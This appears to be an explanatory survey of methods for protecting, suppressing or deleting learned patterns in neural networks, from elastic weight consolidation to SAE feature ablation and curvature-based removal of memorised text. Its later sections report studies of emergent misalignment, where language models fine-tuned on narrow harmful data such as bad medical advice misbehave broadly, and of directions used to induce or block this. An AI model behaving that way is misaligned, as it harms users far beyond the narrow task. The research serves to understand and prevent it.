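Once researchers know that a network uses a pattern, they can protect the pattern during further training, discourage it while the network is learning, or delete it from the finished network. Experiments suggest that a pattern is not reliably worth keeping just because the network's current task depends on it or because people can interpret it.

### Protecting the weights that matter

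A network that learns one task and then trains only on another often loses the first ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes the weights that mattered most to the first task harder to change. If training on task A left weight *i* at the value $\theta^*_{A,i}$, the loss for training on task B becomes

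$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, and λ sets how much task A counts. Each term in the sum acts like a spring that pulls a weight back towards its old value. The stiffness of the spring is the weight's Fisher information, $F_i$, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) writes as

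$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the slope of the log-probability that the network gives to label *y* for input *x*. $F_i$ is therefore large when moving the weight slightly changes the network's predictions a lot. Near a minimum of the loss on task A, $F_i$ equals the curvature of that loss. Moving the weight by a small distance δ then raises the loss on task A by about ½$F_i$δ², which is the penalty when λ is 1.

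Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Ordinary training made the network forget earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task properly, while EWC let it do well on both old and new tasks. They also trained a single network on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1 for human-level play. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC, whereas the network learned to play several games with it.

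Fisher information measures how much the predictions depend on a weight, whatever the reason for the dependence. Suppose a bird classifier has a single weight *w* on a single cue, which is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds and is right in 95% of the training photographs. Training settles on *w* = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The slope then has size 0.05 on photographs where the cue is right and 0.95 where it is wrong, so

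$$F = 0.95 \times 0.05^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0475$$

The result is the same whether the cue is the bird's shape or the water behind it. Suppose the cue is water and training continues on new photographs where the background matches the bird only half the time. The best weight for the background cue on these photographs is zero. With EWC and λ = 10, training would settle on a weight of 2.12, which keeps 72% of the shortcut's strength. The classifier would still assign 89% probability to a guess based only on the background.

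Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, found that a network can carry bias from one task into the next. They compared six methods for learning tasks in sequence, including EWC. In one experiment, colour photographs were common in half of the first task's classes and grey ones in the other half, but the second task had no such bias. To measure the bias that remained, they took images the network classified correctly, switched colour to grey or the reverse, and counted how many it then got wrong. These methods mostly carried over more bias than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the bias grew as the researchers tuned them to favour stability.

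Stability helped when the biased task came second, because it protected what the network had learned from the unbiased first task. The results also depended on the bias. In a task about judging age from faces, ordinary fine-tuning removed a bias linking gender with age. The usual scores for continual learning don't reveal these differences because, as *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out, they don't distinguish success through robust features from success through spurious cues.

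### Interpretable patterns and the cost of losing them

Many researchers have used neurons that respond mainly to one class of image to explain what a network does. To find out whether networks need such neurons, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured each neuron's selectivity as

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

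where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.6 on cats and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then trained networks with the average selectivity, multiplied by a number α, subtracted from the loss. A negative α discourages selective neurons, and a positive one encourages them.

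The researchers trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting. In a ResNet18 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without intervention, and further reductions lowered accuracy. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at the strongest. In a smaller network trained on the simpler CIFAR-10 images, reducing selectivity to a twentieth of its usual level lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points.

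The networks could have kept their selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. The maximum selectivity they found also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed nearly the same. The results, which cover only image classifiers, show that single neurons needn't be selective. The network still needs class information, though, because it has to separate the classes somewhere.

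A syntactic pattern in language models turned out to be more important. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and some of its attention heads focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that this pattern appears suddenly during a steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and that a jump in grammatical accuracy follows. To test whether the pattern matters, they added a term to the loss:

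$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, and γ is the highest attention weight between the two words in a pair. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds. Grammatical accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the correct sentence, so guessing gives 0.5.

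| Attention pattern | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Permanently suppressing the pattern did lasting damage to the model's grammar. On GLUE, a set of broader language tasks, the suppressed model had almost caught up by 300,000 steps, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.74 for the normal model. The pattern therefore seems to matter more for some abilities than for others. But the penalty used to suppress it discourages attention between related words in every head, so it may also block other useful mechanisms that rely on the same connections.

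Chen and colleagues' best-known result is that briefly suppressing the pattern improves the model. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps led to a small but statistically significant gain in loss at 100,000 steps. This probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because they chose 3,000 steps for giving the lowest test loss at that point. The gain was gone by 300,000 steps, so brief suppression seems to speed up learning without changing how good the model eventually becomes. The result is also weak evidence against the pattern's usefulness, because the pattern returned earlier and more strongly after the suppression ended. The effect depended heavily on when suppression ended. Models did worst when the researchers stopped it at around 6,000 steps, while the model was learning an alternative strategy that relied more on distant words. After long suppression, the sudden rise in syntactic attention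 never came.

Chen and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the pattern's strength and grammatical accuracy among 25 published BERT models with different seeds.

### Choosing shortcut features to delete

Someone who can interpret a network's features may be able to spot a shortcut even when it gives the right answer on every training example. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested this with a classifier built on Pythia-70M and trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

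The researchers used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers. They inspected the passages that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. The table shows results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Accuracy on gender should be close to 50%, since a classifier that ignores gender can only match it by chance.

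| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

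Human judgement did at least as well as a selection based on labels that the judges never used, and the retrained classifier came close to one trained on balanced data. But the judges knew what to look for, because they had built the coincidence into the data themselves. Others might miss a less obvious shortcut, and nobody can judge a feature that the SAEs haven't found.

Whether these features are shortcuts depends on the task, as with the water detector. In biographies of women, some of them made words associated with women more likely, which helps a language model predict text.

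Later studies have used language models for part of the judging. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied the method to Gemma 2 2B. It selected the 50 features most closely tied to the unwanted signal and had a language model filter them for interpretability. Scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter made only a moderate difference. The initial selection already relied on knowing which signal was unwanted. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), people had also decided beforehand that backgrounds were the problem. GPT-5-mini then rated descriptions of 4,096 weight components of the image model CLIP from 1 to 5 for how closely they related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers deleted every component rated 3 or higher to make the model more robust on the Waterbirds images.

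Deleting features might also help just by limiting the network, as other regularisation does. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) controlled for this in a model that predicts outcomes from medical text. During fine-tuning, blocking features related to data artefacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

### Separating memorised from general structure

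Inspecting features one by one is slow. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead tried to sort a network's weights automatically, using an approximation of the Fisher information that EWC uses. They aimed to remove the structure behind memorised passages and keep the structure that many inputs share.

For each weight matrix *W*, they recorded the activations going in and the gradients coming back from the loss, and found the main directions of each. If $v_j$ is one of the activation directions and $u_i$ one of the gradient directions, the matrix is a sum of simple components:

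$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

The curvature of a component is approximately the average squared gradient along $u_i$ times the average squared activation along $v_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They did this for two of the three MLP matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model.

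Directions used for memorisation can have low curvature when it is averaged over many examples, even though earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved. Suppose one direction is used for all 1,000 examples in a dataset and has a curvature of 2 on each, while another is used for a single memorised example and has a curvature of 500 there and zero on the rest. The average curvature is 2 for the shared direction and only 0.5 for the other.

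Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove, and with a simpler edit that discards the weakest components of each matrix without using the loss. The percentages in the table show how often the model reproduced a memorised text exactly.

| Edit | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on other text |
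|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| By curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| By component strength | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The curvature edit generalised much better than BalancedSubnet to quotations that were not used to tune either method. But the simpler edit did almost as well, so these results are weak evidence that curvature is what identifies memorised structure. The evidence is better in a model with a billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations survived the curvature edit and 39.6% survived the simpler one.

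In an image classifier, the edit removed most of the memorised labels with almost no loss of useful ability. Merullo and colleagues had given 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the network produced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%. It identified the true class of the same images 66.5% of the time, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

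The edited language model lost abilities that people want to keep. It retained 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, but only 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it repeated the original model's reasoning word for word up to "20 + 80 + 160" and then gave 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy changed little on common types of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

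Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised individual sums or calculated them with precise but rarely used machinery. In either case, low average curvature is a sign that a structure is used on few inputs, and such structures can be valuable. EWC has the same weakness, so protecting this model with Fisher information computed on general text would probably give the directions behind arithmetic little protection. The ranking also depends on the data, since a sample with more arithmetic would raise the curvature of those directions.

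The method still needed some labelled examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit, and Merullo and colleagues warn that deleted memories may return with further training. Curvature can also be uninformative about individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the input instead of the weights, and found that it could indicate when an image generator begins to memorise but not how many copies of a particular image were in its training set.

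### Directions behind emergent misalignment

People sometimes want to remove a pattern even though it is real and the network uses it. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction for this behaviour from differences in average activations. Models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets gave very similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The researchers could induce or reduce misalignment by intervening along the direction.

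This agreement is less independent than agreement between networks trained from scratch. Comparing directions makes sense only if the models share an activation space. In practice, such models come from the same original model and may have inherited the direction from it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model it examined. Recurrence alone doesn't show that these heads affect behaviour or that they do the same job in each model, so the paper tests each question separately.

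A misalignment direction doesn't always transfer between models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* fine-tuned Olmo 3.1 32B on bad medical advice and then ablated the model's own misalignment direction, which reduced its misalignment rate. Ablating a direction taken from a version fine-tuned on insecure code raised the rate. Deleting a supposedly universal direction could therefore make a model worse. The initial rate was only about 4.5%, so it could not have fallen far, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a single shared direction.

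*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers stronger evidence for a shared origin. The researchers identified a small set of directions related to the model's persona and removed them from the activations at every step of a harmful fine-tune. Broad misalignment did not develop, whereas removing a random set of the same size left the misalignment rate at 27.5%. The persona directions overlapped with those for the model's ordinary assistant behaviour, so the intervention might have worked by damaging that behaviour. But when the researchers excluded the overlap from the removal, the misalignment rate was still 0.0%, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 for the model fine-tuned without the intervention.

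Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment without fine-tuning. Removing them from the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect, which fits the paper's interpretation that fine-tuning uses directions the model already has. The paper also reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reduced misalignment with the same operation in models of two other sizes.

Another method lets the model use its existing features but discourages fine-tuning from changing how active they are. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified features whose activity rises or falls as misalignment develops, and penalised movement in those directions. The best of several variants, which used 42 features, reduced misalignment by 95%, while performance on the narrow fine-tuning task rose by about 25% relative to its previous level. Larger sets of features usually also impaired learning of the narrow task.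 The penalty resembles EWC's, except that the researchers chose what to hold in place by its effect on behaviour rather than its importance to an earlier task.

### Why training might favour the broad solution

A model could fit the harmful examples by giving bad advice only about medicine. It may change more broadly because general misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow rule, so training tends to reach it and stay there. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by changing the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tune. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the explanation, but the search was limited, and other training methods might find a stable narrow solution. They also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted which questions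 it would later answer in a misaligned way, which also suggests that the outcome depends partly on structure the model already had.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows that training can at least pass through a narrower solution. Models learned the target task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment while retaining over 90% of the task performance. The two studies are compatible if models learn most of the narrow task first, and further training lowers the loss a little more but also causes broader changes. That would make the broad solution more stable over training steps. However, only 2 of the 12 open models tested showed consistent misalignment, so the explanation can't apply equally to all models.

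The behaviour is also sensitive to the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reduced it considerably by changing the format but not the content of the training examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from differences in answer length. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. A general solution that training reaches easily may therefore not be hard to undo.

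### Criteria for keeping a pattern

These experiments support five criteria. Researchers can measure the first four, but each measurement involves choices that depend on what people value. The fifth is a value judgement that experiments can inform.

| Criterion | What researchers can measure | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How the output changes after an ablation, compared with a control | Which behaviours matter |
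| Breadth of tasks | How many tasks or inputs depend on the pattern | Whether rare abilities deserve protection |
| Survival under shifted data | Whether the pattern still predicts well in new conditions | Which conditions to prepare for |
| Cost of loss | What the network can no longer do without the pattern | How much loss is acceptable, and for what benefit |
| Desirability of the effect | Which behaviours the pattern produces | Whether anyone should want them |

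Adding up scores on these criteria would be a mistake, because a good result on one can change what another means. Broad use is a reason to keep a sound mechanism, but it is the problem with the persona directions, because it lets a few bad medical answers affect the model's behaviour everywhere. The machinery for arithmetic is used narrowly, but most people would want to keep it because losing it does a lot of damage.

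The harm from losing a pattern also depends on whether the network is already trained, as with attention sinks. Developers editing a deployed model need to know how removing the pattern would affect it, while those designing a new model need to know whether it could work without the pattern. For example, class-selective neurons seem largely unnecessary in new image classifiers, but deleting them from an existing classifier may still harm its performance.

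A misalignment direction may recur just as reliably as a useful feature, so pooling recurring sparse autoencoder (SAE) features doesn't show which of them are worth keeping.

Whether a pattern is desirable often depends on how the model uses it, and deleting the pattern may remove the useful uses along with the unwanted ones. For example, a model may need the persona directions involved in unwanted behaviour to write a convincing villain or recognise a scam. *BLOCK-EM*'s penalty suits such cases better than deletion because it leaves the features in place and only discourages fine-tuning from giving them a larger role.
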